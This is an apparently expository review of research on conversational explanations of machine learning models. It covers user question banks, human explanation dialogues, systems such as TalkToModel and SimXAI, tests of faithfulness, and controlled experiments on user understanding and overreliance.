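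Practitioners often ranked "why" and "why not" as the most important types of question, because users ask them when an output is surprising. They ranked the other three types lower, and only three of the 170 user questions belonged to them. This may reflect unfamiliarity more than lack of interest, since few commercial products offered such explanations at the time and the practitioners could readily think of uses for them. One, who worked on an inventory tool, complained that LIME might attribute a forecast of poor sales to a garment's boot cut but not show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

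These participants were designers speaking for their users, and all worked at one company. For a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), Liao, Pribić and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, who imagined using a planned system with tools to explain a neural network's predictions of unplanned hospital stays. On average, each came up with six questions. One participant started with why a patient was at risk, then asked what she could change in the patient's care and what had worked for similar patients. She asked about the algorithm and its training data only when the interviewers asked what would make her comfortable using the system.

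The interviewers also asked people why they wanted the information they asked for and what a good answer would look like. This matters because people can ask the same question for different reasons. The participant who asked about the algorithm wanted to know when she could rely on it, since she would be responsible for the decision. A designer in the 2020 interviews who worked on a clinical tool thought that doctors wanted "more discussions about the output, rather than how you get there". A chatbot can meet that need with sound medical evidence for its recommendation, even if that evidence played no part in producing the recommendation. But someone trying to work out when the model will fail needs a faithful explanation.

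Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested the question bank with 12 art historians, who thought aloud while using an AI system that searches museum collections for similar images. The system had no chat explainer. The researchers found 11 kinds of question that the bank lacked. Many were practical, such as what a button does or which museum a picture comes from. Another was whether the system learns from the user's interaction.

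Sipos and colleagues also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart, and often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" An explainer that has to sort messages into types will presumably have the same trouble. Users, for their part, do not always notice that an explanation cannot answer their question, a problem that *Explanation Navigator* (2026) explores through interviews.

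### What chatbot users ask for

When the explained model is a chatbot, people have some of the same complaints. *PlanGlow* (2025) describes a study with 28 people that preceded the design of a study-planning assistant. Ten had already used AI tools to make study plans, and nine of those had run into problems, including vague explanations without evidence. Participants also made plans with GPT-4o, and any reasons given for a plan came from GPT-4o itself. They wanted it to explain better why each topic was relevant and to let them edit the plan in steps.

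People disagree about how long a chatbot's replies should be. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people just after they had used a chatbot, and many complained that the replies were too wordy. But one participant in a study of ChatGPT by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on the answer. These wishes may be compatible if people want more evidence in fewer words, but designers cannot assume that they do.

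### How people explain things to each other

A list of questions doesn't help much in deciding how an explainer should conduct the rest of the conversation, so researchers have studied dialogues between people. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) analyzes 65 conversations from *5 Levels*, a *Wired* video series. In each episode, an expert explains a topic such as blockchain or gravity to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a fellow expert.

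Five annotators labelled each of the 1,550 turns with one of ten "explanation moves". They agreed only moderately, so the researchers combined their labels, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators.

| Move | Share of expert's turns | Share of listener's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Provide an explanation | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| Test prior knowledge | 14.1% | 0.1% |
| Give feedback, for example by correcting an error | 7.7% | 29.5% |
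| Test understanding | 7.1% | 0% |
| Request an explanation | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Signal understanding | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Add extra information | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Assess the other person by rephrasing or hinting | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Signal non-understanding | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Other | 4.1% | 3.6% |

More than a third of the listeners' turns provided an explanation, often in answer to the expert's question about what they already knew. The experts adapted to the listener. Checking questions were most common with children, while talk about related topics rose from 8.4% of turns with children to 30.9% with colleagues.

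Listeners in the corpus expressed disagreement in only 10 of their 760 turns, which is unsurprising when an expert is explaining established science on camera. The producers also seem to have trimmed the videos a little. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) uses less staged material, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It includes only threads of at least six turns, in which the asker returns with questions or feedback and others clarify.

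Wachsmuth and Alshomary took their approach from Rohlfing and colleagues, who argued in *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2021) that the explainer and the listener build an explanation together, or "co-construct" it. Rohlfing and colleagues think an explainer cannot work out the ideal explanation beforehand, because people differ in what they need and find difficult, and these things emerge only as the two talk. Much research on explainable AI assumes instead that there is one ideal explanation, perhaps adjusted to the listener.

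This is a convincing account of how someone comes to understand gravity. When a chatbot explains itself, though, the user should help decide which causes to discuss and how to discuss them, but not what the causes were.

### People working out an unfamiliar system

Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI explain AI?*, tested how co-construction works when one party is a chatbot. The model to be explained was Artemis, a simulation in which cats gradually learn to dodge falling hot dogs. Users could adjust it with sliders, some with obscure names such as "Top K". The explainer was Pythia, a separate chatbot based on GPT-4, which appeared next to Artemis on the screen and could draw on its source code. The 77 participants had 10 to 20 minutes to figure out how the system worked.

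The researchers used conversation analysis, which examines recordings in fine detail, including pauses and, in this study, mouse movements. Their article presents three short extracts from sessions where people worked in pairs. In one, a couple asks Pythia who it wants to win. Pythia replies that it has no preferences and that the point is to watch the cats improve. The wife reads out the part about the cats improving and concludes, despite Pythia's denial, that the AI "plays for cats". She treats the explainer and the simulation as one player in a game.

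In another extract, two women believe that pressing "reset" locks in the slider values they have chosen, when it actually restores the defaults. They have worked out a careful routine of pressing the button and then quickly setting the sliders again, and they take what they see on screen as confirmation. They do not ask Pythia in the extract what the button does. People in several other sessions thought they could train the cats by moving the mouse or pressing the arrow keys, which had no effect.

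The third extract shows two men waiting for an answer from Pythia, which took 10 to 30 seconds to reply. By the time the text appears, they are discussing something else. The text is dense, and they murmur parts of it as they read. At the end, Pythia asks whether they understand the role of mutation in genetic algorithms. They laugh, wonder whether they dare say yes, and type that they understand to some extent and would like it to elaborate.

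Response times have changed since 2023, but the other difficulties do not depend much on speed. An explainer that only responds to questions cannot correct a false belief that nobody mentions. Klowait and colleagues conclude that the chatbot became an explainer only when participants chose to treat it as a conversational partner.

### Design choices

Designers must decide whether the system or the user should take the initiative. In the *5 Levels* conversations the experts usually led, asking 183 of the 245 check questions, whereas Pythia wrote only after someone sent it a message. Feldhus (2024), who helped build InterroLang and LLMCheckup, criticizes such systems for merely answering requests and proposes giving them a strategy for managing the dialogue. A system has the strongest reason to take the initiative when it can detect a user's mistake, as Pythia could have done if it had been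 able to observe the sliders and the reset button. But interruptions can disrupt users' work, and one IBM designer reported that doctors cared most about not having their workflow broken. A reasonable compromise is for the system to speak up about a likely misunderstanding and otherwise wait.

Checking understanding is worthwhile because people seldom volunteer that they are lost. Listeners in the *Wired* videos signalled that they didn't understand in only 16 of 760 turns. The experts asked about prior knowledge roughly twice as often as they tested understanding, so an explainer might first ask what the user knows and then check understanding after a difficult step. When Pythia asked the two men directly, they admitted they were uncertain. Asking them to predict what the cats would do at a higher mutation rate would have revealed more, since people can believe they understand when they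 don't.

The experts averaged about 44 words per turn and the listeners 22. These figures come from speech, and people can skim text, so they are not a word limit for a chatbot. They do suggest giving one or two main reasons first and offering the rest, which would also suit users who want to read different amounts. The offer should include the evidence as well as a longer argument.

The question bank can supply those offers. Users rarely asked "what if" questions in Liao and colleagues' interviews, perhaps because they did not know they could. They would learn this from a button or a suggested question. When the model explains itself, "What would have changed the answer?" is a safer suggestion than "Was it the capital letters?", which could lead the model to agree. For a "what if" question, the software should run the altered input in a fresh chat.

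Finally, the explainer should show how it interpreted the user's reply. Nguyen and colleagues' agent asks the user to rephrase when it cannot match a question to one in the bank with enough confidence. It could also display the matched question, so that users would notice a wrong match. With a language model, the system also needs to show what the reply has changed. Suppose the newspaper moderator writes that capitals shouldn't matter. The model could answer that it is treating this as a new instruction and will disregard capitals in later comments, but that this doesn't explain why it flagged the first one. The moderator could then correct the model if they were asking about the first decision.

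The studies behind these proposals did not test them against alternatives. The counts from human dialogue describe what experts did on camera, but they do not show that listeners learned more because of it.

### Preferences and understanding

The same caution applies to the interviews by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose participants were eager for explanations in dialogue but were comparing tools they knew with a system they had to imagine. One predicted that it would "totally revolutionize" how medicine uses machine learning. Their enthusiasm is good evidence that they found the existing tools frustrating, but it doesn't show that talking to a diagnostic model would help them understand it better.

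Kim, Vaughan and colleagues recorded what people said and how well they did. In the first part of their research, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Its explanations gave reasons to believe its answers but did not describe how it had reached them. Participants called these explanations important for judging reliability. Yet when ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases.

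They then did the same tasks again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they submitted the same answer as before, and in the other three they changed a wrong answer to a right one. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so some people became surer of answers they had not changed. The sample is too small to establish how much follow-up questions help.

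The second part was an experiment with 308 people, who saw prepared responses from a fictional assistant called Theta and could not converse with it. Half of its answers were wrong. When a response included an explanation, participants rated its justification more highly, felt more confident and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. They also relied more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

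## Conversational explanation systems and tests of their accuracy

Unlike Theta, systems that answer questions about another model have to work out what the user wants, run a suitable analysis and report the result correctly. They can fail at any of these steps.

### One question and one follow-up

*SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short exchange between a user and TalkToModel, a chat system for questioning models that work on tables of data. The model being explained is a classifier that predicts diabetes from eight features, including glucose and body mass index (BMI). The user asks "What if the glucose was 50?" and then "What if it was 105?"

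TalkToModel first translates the request into a command in a small formal language, roughly "take this patient, set glucose to 50, predict". The user did not say which patient, so the system has to get that from earlier in the chat. The command also determines the operation, in this case testing an altered input rather than, say, ranking features. TalkToModel then changes the glucose value in a copy of the patient's record and runs the classifier on it. Finally, it uses a prepared sentence to tell the user that with glucose at 50 the patient is still likely not to have diabetes.

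In the follow-up, "it" means glucose, but TalkToModel left glucose at 50, set the BMI to 105 and reported that the patient was likely to have diabetes. The classifier made that prediction for a record with those values, so the reply was accurate but didn't answer the user's question. It stated both values, so an attentive user could have noticed the mistake. SimXAI, which Nguyen and colleagues built to replace the conversational part of such systems, set glucose to 105 and reported that diabetes was still unlikely.

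"What if it were lower?" would be harder to answer, because the system also needs a number. It can ask how much lower, or choose a value and tell the user which.

However the system interprets the follow-up, the conversation itself never reaches the classifier, which receives only eight numbers.

### Mediators and TalkToModel

In June 2022, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, in *Mediators*, proposed a design for explaining language models in this way. It was a position paper, and its running example was a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A Mediator is a separate conversational agent that stands between the model and the user in a six-step loop:

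1. The user gives the model an input.
2. The model makes a prediction.
3. The Mediator generates explanations of the prediction.
4. The Mediator discusses them with the user.
5. The user asks follow-up questions, and steps 4 and 5 repeat until the user is satisfied.
6. The model learns from the user's corrections.

In the sixth and most ambitious step, Feldhus and colleagues wanted to use feedback from users to train the explained model and the component that generates explanations, and to update the system's record of what the user knows. They excluded bare complaints such as "This explanation is wrong", and they worried that a model could get worse by learning from users' misconceptions. Most later systems stop at step 5.

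*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) came out a month later and appeared in a journal in 2023. Slack, Krishna and colleagues built TalkToModel around a grammar that defines every command the system can run. The grammar covers 30 of the 31 questions they took from the XAI Question Bank. Two of its operations retrieve the last group of patients or the last analysis from the conversation, so the system can handle requests like "Now show me for people predicted incorrectly."

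A language model called T5 translates users' requests into commands. Slack and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of automatically generated requests, then tested it on requests that crowd workers had rephrased. It produced exactly the right command for 77% of requests about diabetes, 66% about reoffending and 64% about credit. When the command combined operations in a way not found in the training data, accuracy fell to between 24% and 51%. The software restricts T5 to commands the grammar allows. This prevents crashes from malformed commands, but it also means that a mistranslated request usually still produces a valid command and a confident reply.

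TalkToModel also chooses between feature-importance methods, as most of Lakkaraju and colleagues' interviewees had wanted. Different methods can rank the features differently, so the system tests each ranking on the explained model. It adds random noise to the features that a ranking puts at the top and measures how far the prediction moves:

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here f is the classifier's predicted probability, x is the patient's record, and εₙ is the noise in the nth of N = 10,000 trials. The mask m has a 1 for each feature that receives noise and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. The system calculates this for the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to half the features, and adds up the results. The total should be high if the top-ranked features are ones to which the classifier is sensitive. TalkToModel uses whichever of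 five methods, four versions of LIME and one of SHAP, has the highest total, though even that method may still rank the features poorly.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard that offered similar analyses of the diabetes classifier. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool. Of the questions they attempted, the health workers got 92% right with TalkToModel and 66% with the dashboard. The trained group got 100% and 63%. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

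The study's questions were mostly lookups, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49. Two questions about the top features for one patient caused almost half the errors made with the dashboard, because the answer took several clicks to find. The study is good evidence that a chat makes results easier to find, which is a smaller benefit than understanding the classifier. One of the trained participants was unimpressed by the speed and said, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

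Slack and colleagues also report that the conversational system failed to resolve only 6 of more than 1,000 messages. This is hard to reconcile with the parser's accuracy on the diabetes test, where it got 77% of requests exactly right. Perhaps the participants asked simpler questions, or perhaps the count leaves out requests that the system misread but ran without an error.

### Language models as the explained model

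InterroLang applied this design to language models in 2023. It explained three small classifiers, one that sorted lines of dialogue by purpose, one that answered yes/no questions about a passage, and one that flagged offensive tweets. Feldhus and colleagues added clarification questions, which the system asks when two interpretations of a message seem likely or a necessary detail is missing. Their parser chose exactly the right command for 79% to 84% of the questions study participants typed.

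In a forward simulation test, six people, four of them developers of the system, saw a text and a series of explanations, and guessed the classifier's label when they felt ready. They usually wanted about four turns of explanation before guessing. They guessed correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, and were most accurate with free-text rationales.

These scores probably overstate how good the explanations are. The classifiers were right on 72% of the yes/no questions and 81% of the tweets, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged the text correctly would have matched the classifiers about that often. The language model that wrote the rationales had also already seen the label. A rationale that mentions "multiple instances of insults" all but reveals that label, so the reader can guess correctly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

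LLMCheckup (2024) replaced the separate models with a single one. Wang and colleagues tried language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters in this role and split the interpretation of requests into two prompts, one to choose the operation and one to fill in the details. On 119 test requests, this split raised the share of exactly correct commands from 47–67% to 64–88%, depending on the model. The software also deletes any case number the model makes up. Wang and colleagues did not test the system with users.

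### SimXAI

Some of the same researchers later built SimXAI, which came out in October 2026. It uses an off-the-shelf language model with 8 billion parameters to read the conversation and call functions that run the analyses. The system has no grammar, specially trained parser or reply templates.

For each message, the language model decides whether it needs a function. If not, it answers from what it learned in training, which is fine for defining a term but would be a guess for a question about the classifier. Otherwise it picks a function and fills in the inputs from the message. If an input is missing, it searches the earlier conversation and, if that fails, asks the user. Once it has every input, it runs the function and writes a reply based on the result.

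Most of the 11 functions are based on the XAI Question Bank. One returns a prediction, one describes the model's overall behavior, and five answer the bank's "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this" questions. The remaining four describe the model's performance, its data, the model itself and the meaning of its outputs. To explain another model, a developer connects these functions to that model's tools.

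Nguyen and colleagues tested the conversational layer with questions about text, sentiment and heart-rate models.

| What they tested | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right function, single message | 462 requests | 86% |
| Right function, short conversation | 26 requests | 88% |
| Right function, long conversation about sentiment | 40 requests | 92.5% |
| Right function, long conversation about heart rate | 31 requests | 96% |
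| Reply faithful to the tool's output | 71 question–answer pairs | 93.6% (sentiment), 91.5% (heart rate) |
| Sensible use of earlier conversation | Requests that depended on it | 90.9% (sentiment), 94.7% (heart rate) |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that accuracy rises with conversation length because the extra context helps the model. That may be so, but the long conversations differed in more than length. GPT-5.1 wrote them, in some cases after seeing the list of functions, and five members of the research group rated their realism at 3.75 out of 5. The sets are also very small, with 96% accuracy on 31 requests amounting to one mistake.

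The scores in the first four rows measure only whether the system chose the right function. TalkToModel's BMI mistake would have counted as correct, because the system ran the right kind of analysis on the wrong feature. The score in the last row comes closer to testing for such errors, because it measures whether the reply took proper account of the user's earlier messages.

The user study is more informative. Thirty people without special expertise each questioned the diabetes classifier through two versions of TalkToModel, the original and one with SimXAI as the conversational layer. Both versions used the same classifier and explanation tools. With each version, participants answered nine multiple-choice questions about the data, the predictions and what would change them, some of which required a follow-up.

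Participants got 59.0% of their answers right with the original and 92.1% with SimXAI, excluding questions they marked as impossible to answer. Counting those as wrong gives 53.3% and 84.1%, still a gain of about 31 percentage points. Turns per correct answer fell from 2.70 to 1.32, mostly because participants gave more correct answers, as the average conversation only shortened from 12.4 turns to 10.0. Of the 30 participants, 24 preferred SimXAI.

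The original system did much worse here than in Slack and colleagues' study, where health workers used it to correctly answer 92% of the questions they attempted. The follow-up questions may explain the difference, since they exposed the system's weakest point. The system also dates from 2022 and used older, smaller language models, so part of the improvement over it may come from general progress in language models.

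Because the tools were identical, the study gives strong evidence that misunderstandings in the conversation had kept users from answering some questions correctly. It does not show whether the answers counted as correct were true of the classifier. The correct answer to "What is the most important feature?" was whichever feature the tool ranked first. If the tool had been wrong, participants who repeated its answer would still have been marked correct.

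### Two kinds of faithfulness

A tool-based explanation can therefore be unfaithful because its wording misreports the tool's output or because that output misrepresents the explained model. SimXAI's scores of 91.5% and 93.6% concern only the wording, as Nguyen and colleagues stress.

#### From the tool's output to the wording

Templates make wording errors unlikely because they copy the result into a fixed sentence. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues examined what happens when a language model writes the sentence instead. They took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which a chat system explained models for credit approval and diabetes risk. For each exchange, they had a GPT-4-series model write a new reply from the same tool output, with instructions to add nothing of its own. Nine AI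 experts and 11 laypeople then rated the original and new replies from 1 to 5, though many did not rate every exchange.

Both groups found the language model's replies more coherent, plausible and useful than the template replies. For factual correctness, the experts rated the model's replies 3.8 on average and the template replies 4.5. The laypeople rated them 3.8 and 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

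The language model did worst with SHAP scores, where the experts rated its factual correctness at 2.35, against 4.55 for the templates. The original system displayed the scores as a bar chart and adjusted the direction of the bars to make the chart easier to read. This adjustment was explained in the prompt, but the language model sometimes followed the usual convention instead and got the direction of an effect wrong. It did not have this problem when the tool's output was already a passage of text.

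The raters agreed so little about factual correctness that the averages deserve caution. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the three most consistent experts was 0.02. Their agreement on the SHAP replies was higher, at about 0.3, so that result is a little more reliable. The templates were also sometimes clumsy, which may have helped the language model on the other ratings. Still, laypeople tended to prefer the model's replies even for SHAP, where it made the most mistakes. Feustel and colleagues see a risk of overreliance in this preference, although ratings cannot measure whether people rely on the replies too much.

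One solution is to keep the results away from the language model. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, do this in a version of Explainability Assistant that explains a decision tree for diagnosing heart disease. The language model chooses the functions and writes a sentence about what it is going to do. The software then runs the functions and displays the results through templates. Because the language model never sees the results, it cannot misreport them, and the patients' records never leave the hospital's own computers. The user can see which functions ran and rephrase the question if the choice was wrong.

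This makes the conversation less flexible. If the user asks what would happen with a lower value for "the top one", the language model has no information about which feature ranked highest. Barbu and colleagues compared the system with a dashboard in a study of only five people. They found strengths in both, and the three who were interviewed wanted a tool that combined the two.

#### From the explained model to the tool's output

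Even a perfectly worded explanation is wrong if the tool behind it returns a wrong result. This risk depends on the operation. A "what if" test runs the explained model on the altered input, so its result is correct by construction, but a feature ranking is an estimate and can mislead.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built FAX, a system that uses the first kind of operation to check the second. The models it explained were three programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game, each with different priorities. The explainer was a language model, Qwen3-32B, with access to SHAP and other tools. It drafts an explanation, splits it into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. For example, if the draft claims that the program made a stone pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. It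 drops or rewrites claims that fail, and leaves out or hedges those it cannot settle.

The researchers scored each explanation by counterfactual simulation, with a language model in place of a person. The model derived five predictions from the explanation about what the program would do in altered scenes, and the researchers ran the program to see which came true. FAX scored 0.46, the same system without the checks scored 0.17, and a language model with no tools scored 0.14, although all three wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations.

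Having the language model reconsider its draft without running any tests did not help, giving a score of 0.18. A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure about that reason?" is requesting much the same thing, although Kim and colleagues studied explanations of a separate model. Running the tests increased the number of tokens used per answer from about 15,000 to 39,000. No people took part in the study, so it is unknown whether the better explanations would help anyone understand the programs.

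Kim and colleagues also used TalkToModel's three datasets, where chance is 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, ahead of TalkToModel (0.65) and FAX (0.70). It presumably predicted the classifiers' behavior from familiar associations, such as the one between high glucose and diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers, the language model's score dropped, while FAX's stayed at about 0.7. So on familiar data, a good score may show only that the explained model behaves as one would expect. The user studies of TalkToModel and SimXAI both used the diabetes data.

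### When the explainer only describes itself

A chatbot usually explains its own answers without separate explanation tools, which has advantages. SimXAI can answer only with the functions a developer has connected, whereas a chatbot can offer a reason for anything it has written, including its choice of tone or the order of its arguments. It can also give reasons in terms of ideas, which are often easier to follow than scores for individual words. Anyone can ask a chatbot for its reasons without access to the model's internals, which some tools require and companies rarely give to outsiders.

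Wang and colleagues go further and call self-explanation "crucial for faithfulness", contrasting it with systems that rely on outside language models. Their concern is reasonable for rationales like InterroLang's, but a model that made the decision itself may still describe it wrongly.

Researchers can compare SimXAI's wording with the tool's output, but a self-explanation has no tool output behind it, so they can only compare it with the model's behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a simulatability test for this. The paper likens a self-explanation to the simple models that tools such as LIME use to approximate a complex one. The analogy is helpful, but LIME fits its simple model to outputs it has collected, while a chatbot normally collects none before it explains itself.

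The problem is worst for follow-up questions. TalkToModel answers "What if it was 105?" by running the classifier again, whereas a chatbot's reply to such a question about itself is usually an untested prediction, like the one the newspaper moderator had to check. LLMCheckup makes some of these predictions easy to test. Users can ask the language model for a counterfactual, an altered text that is supposed to change its answer, and then submit that text as a new input to see whether it does.

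## Controlled experiments: understanding and reliance when people can ask questions

In the user studies of TalkToModel and SimXAI, the chat stayed open while people answered questions about the diabetes classifier, so they could look up the answers without learning anything. Other experiments remove the explainer before the test, or have people make decisions with advice that is sometimes wrong. In most of these experiments, a separate explainer answers questions about a small predictive model.

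### Learning how a model behaves

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) gave participants explanations of a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, occupation and investment results. One group got a written report containing every available explanation. The other group picked questions from a list, such as which attributes had the biggest impact, and the same explanations appeared one at a time in a chat window. They could not type their own questions.

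Participants first classified a set of people by intuition alone. In the learning phase, they guessed the outcome for each new case, saw the model's prediction and the explanations, and then predicted the outcome for a slightly altered version. Finally, they returned to the original cases and guessed the model's predictions without help. The two groups started out about equal, but the group that chose its questions did better on the final test (p ≈ 0.004). Its members did not feel that they understood the model better than the others did.

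The result is encouraging, but Mindlin and colleagues analyzed only 107 of the 200 participants. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks, or justified their final answers with "work-life balance", an attribute with random values that the explanations always ranked last. Someone who cited it may have been inattentive, or may have paid attention and still misunderstood the model. Excluding people who misunderstood removes some of those who learned least, which could distort the comparison if one group had more of them.

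Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 question-askers who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions, typically beginning with the most important attributes and then asking what would happen if a single attribute changed. The others more often started with questions about single attributes and stopped sooner. Both groups rated the single-attribute questions least useful. Participants chose their own sequence of questions, so the more successful ones may simply have been more diligent.

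In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) let 60 participants ask anything they liked about an explanation of an image classifier. These participants chatted with a human expert, whom they believed to be an AI system. Another 60 spent 15 minutes, the average length of a chat, reading an explanation and the text that came with it. The study used three classifiers, which were right about 84%, 72% and 57% of the time. The explanations came from LIME or from Grad-CAM, which colors the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction.

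Before and after the dialogue, participants looked at five images and chose which of three classifiers they thought would be most accurate on new images. All three gave the same label for each image, so only their explanations differed. For instance, a classifier that used both the head and the body of a Siamese cat was a better choice than one that also used the background.

| Explanation tool | Group | Correct before | Correct after |
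|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Chat | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Chat | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

The people who chatted also said they understood the explanations better and trusted them more. But the experiment compares being taught by an expert with rereading the same page. Most of the questions were about basic machine learning concepts or how the explanation tools work, and the people who reread the page had nobody to ask. Zhang and colleagues also picked images for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, which won't always be the case in practice. A language model might teach this material as well as the expert did, but the experiment did not test one.

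Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave their comparison group better help. The model being explained predicted hourly bike rentals from weather, season and time of day. They deliberately trained it on too little data so that it made noticeable mistakes, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw plots of how each feature affected the predictions. One group could also question a chatbot, built on an OpenAI language model, with access to the rental model. The other group had a fixed set of questions and answers on the topics the chatbot was designed to cover.

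Participants practiced on 16 cases with feedback on their own accuracy and the model's, and then predicted rentals for new cases without feedback or assistance. Their predictions were off by 99.31 rentals on average, compared with 120.56 for the model. The average error was 100.73 in the chat group and 97.87 in the other group. On multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved, the chat group got 50% right and the other group 47%, compared with 20% for guessing. At locating the model's errors, the chat group scored 34% and the other group 31%, compared with 17% for guessing. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

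Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this. That seems too confident, since a study of 42 people can reliably detect only a large difference. Participants also made little use of the assistance. Because every participant had some assistance, it is unclear whether either kind helped. People may have beaten the model because of the feedback, or because they already knew that few people cycle in very strong wind.

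A more attentive explainer may not help much either. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.1 explain the board game Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle, rather than itself or another model. They instructed it only to act as an explainer for some participants, and for others also to monitor what the person understood and adjust its help accordingly.

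Among the 277 participants in the analysis, those who got the more attentive version sent more messages and rated its teaching behavior at 4.1 out of 5 on average, against 3.7 for the basic version. But they answered 74.6% of the factual questions correctly, against 75.1% for the others, and 69.5% of the questions that required applying the knowledge, against 67.0%. Both gaps are too small to count as a difference. Perhaps the model did not follow its instructions well enough. In 14 conversations where participants signalled that they were lost, its language became simpler on average for sleep and black holes but considerably more complex for Quarto.

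### Deciding whether to follow the model

Someone who has learned how a model works still has to decide when to follow it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people each judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants first decided on their own, then saw the prediction of a classifier that was right 70% of the time. They could then change their decision.

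The five groups differed in how they could explore the prediction. One group got no explanation. A second had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including SHAP and a tool for testing altered applications. A third used the same tools by clicking on questions in a scripted chat. A fourth had a version of this chat that drew their attention to the three features they had named as reasons for their first decision. The fifth could type freely to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which ran the tools and put the results into words.

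| Group | Final decision agreed with the classifier | Switched when the classifier was right and they were wrong | Kept their decision when they were right and the classifier was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
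| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four kinds of explanation made people agree with the classifier more often, including when it was wrong. Without explanations, people who had been right when the classifier was wrong kept their decision 57% of the time. With the GPT-4 chat, they did so only 11% of the time, a clear case of overreliance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because following the classifier helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had found a similar pattern with the fictional assistant Theta, whose explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

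The effect of having any explanation at all is much better established than the claim that the language model made matters worse than other interfaces did. The GPT-4 group kept correct decisions significantly less often than the dashboard group, but not significantly less often than the groups with scripted chats. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, so the plan they had registered before collecting data did not cover it. The scores for keeping a correct decision are also imprecise, since the classifier was wrong on only about three of the ten loans.

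The tests do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the chat led to a better understanding of the classifier than the dashboard did. Ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. Participants also named the three features most important to their own decisions, and He and colleagues scored how well these matched SHAP's ranking for the classifier. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this than the other groups with explanations. This is an odd measure of understanding, because someone who understood the classifier perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

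### The illusion of explanatory depth

He et al. suspect that the interfaces caused overreliance by giving people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain something in more depth than one can. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of someone who is surprised to find it hard to explain how a toilet works.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated the illusion. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their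 knowledge of facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied non-technical users, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers online. The participants used SHAP explanations of individual predictions to form ideas about how the model behaved in general. They became less confident in their understanding once the researchers examined it.

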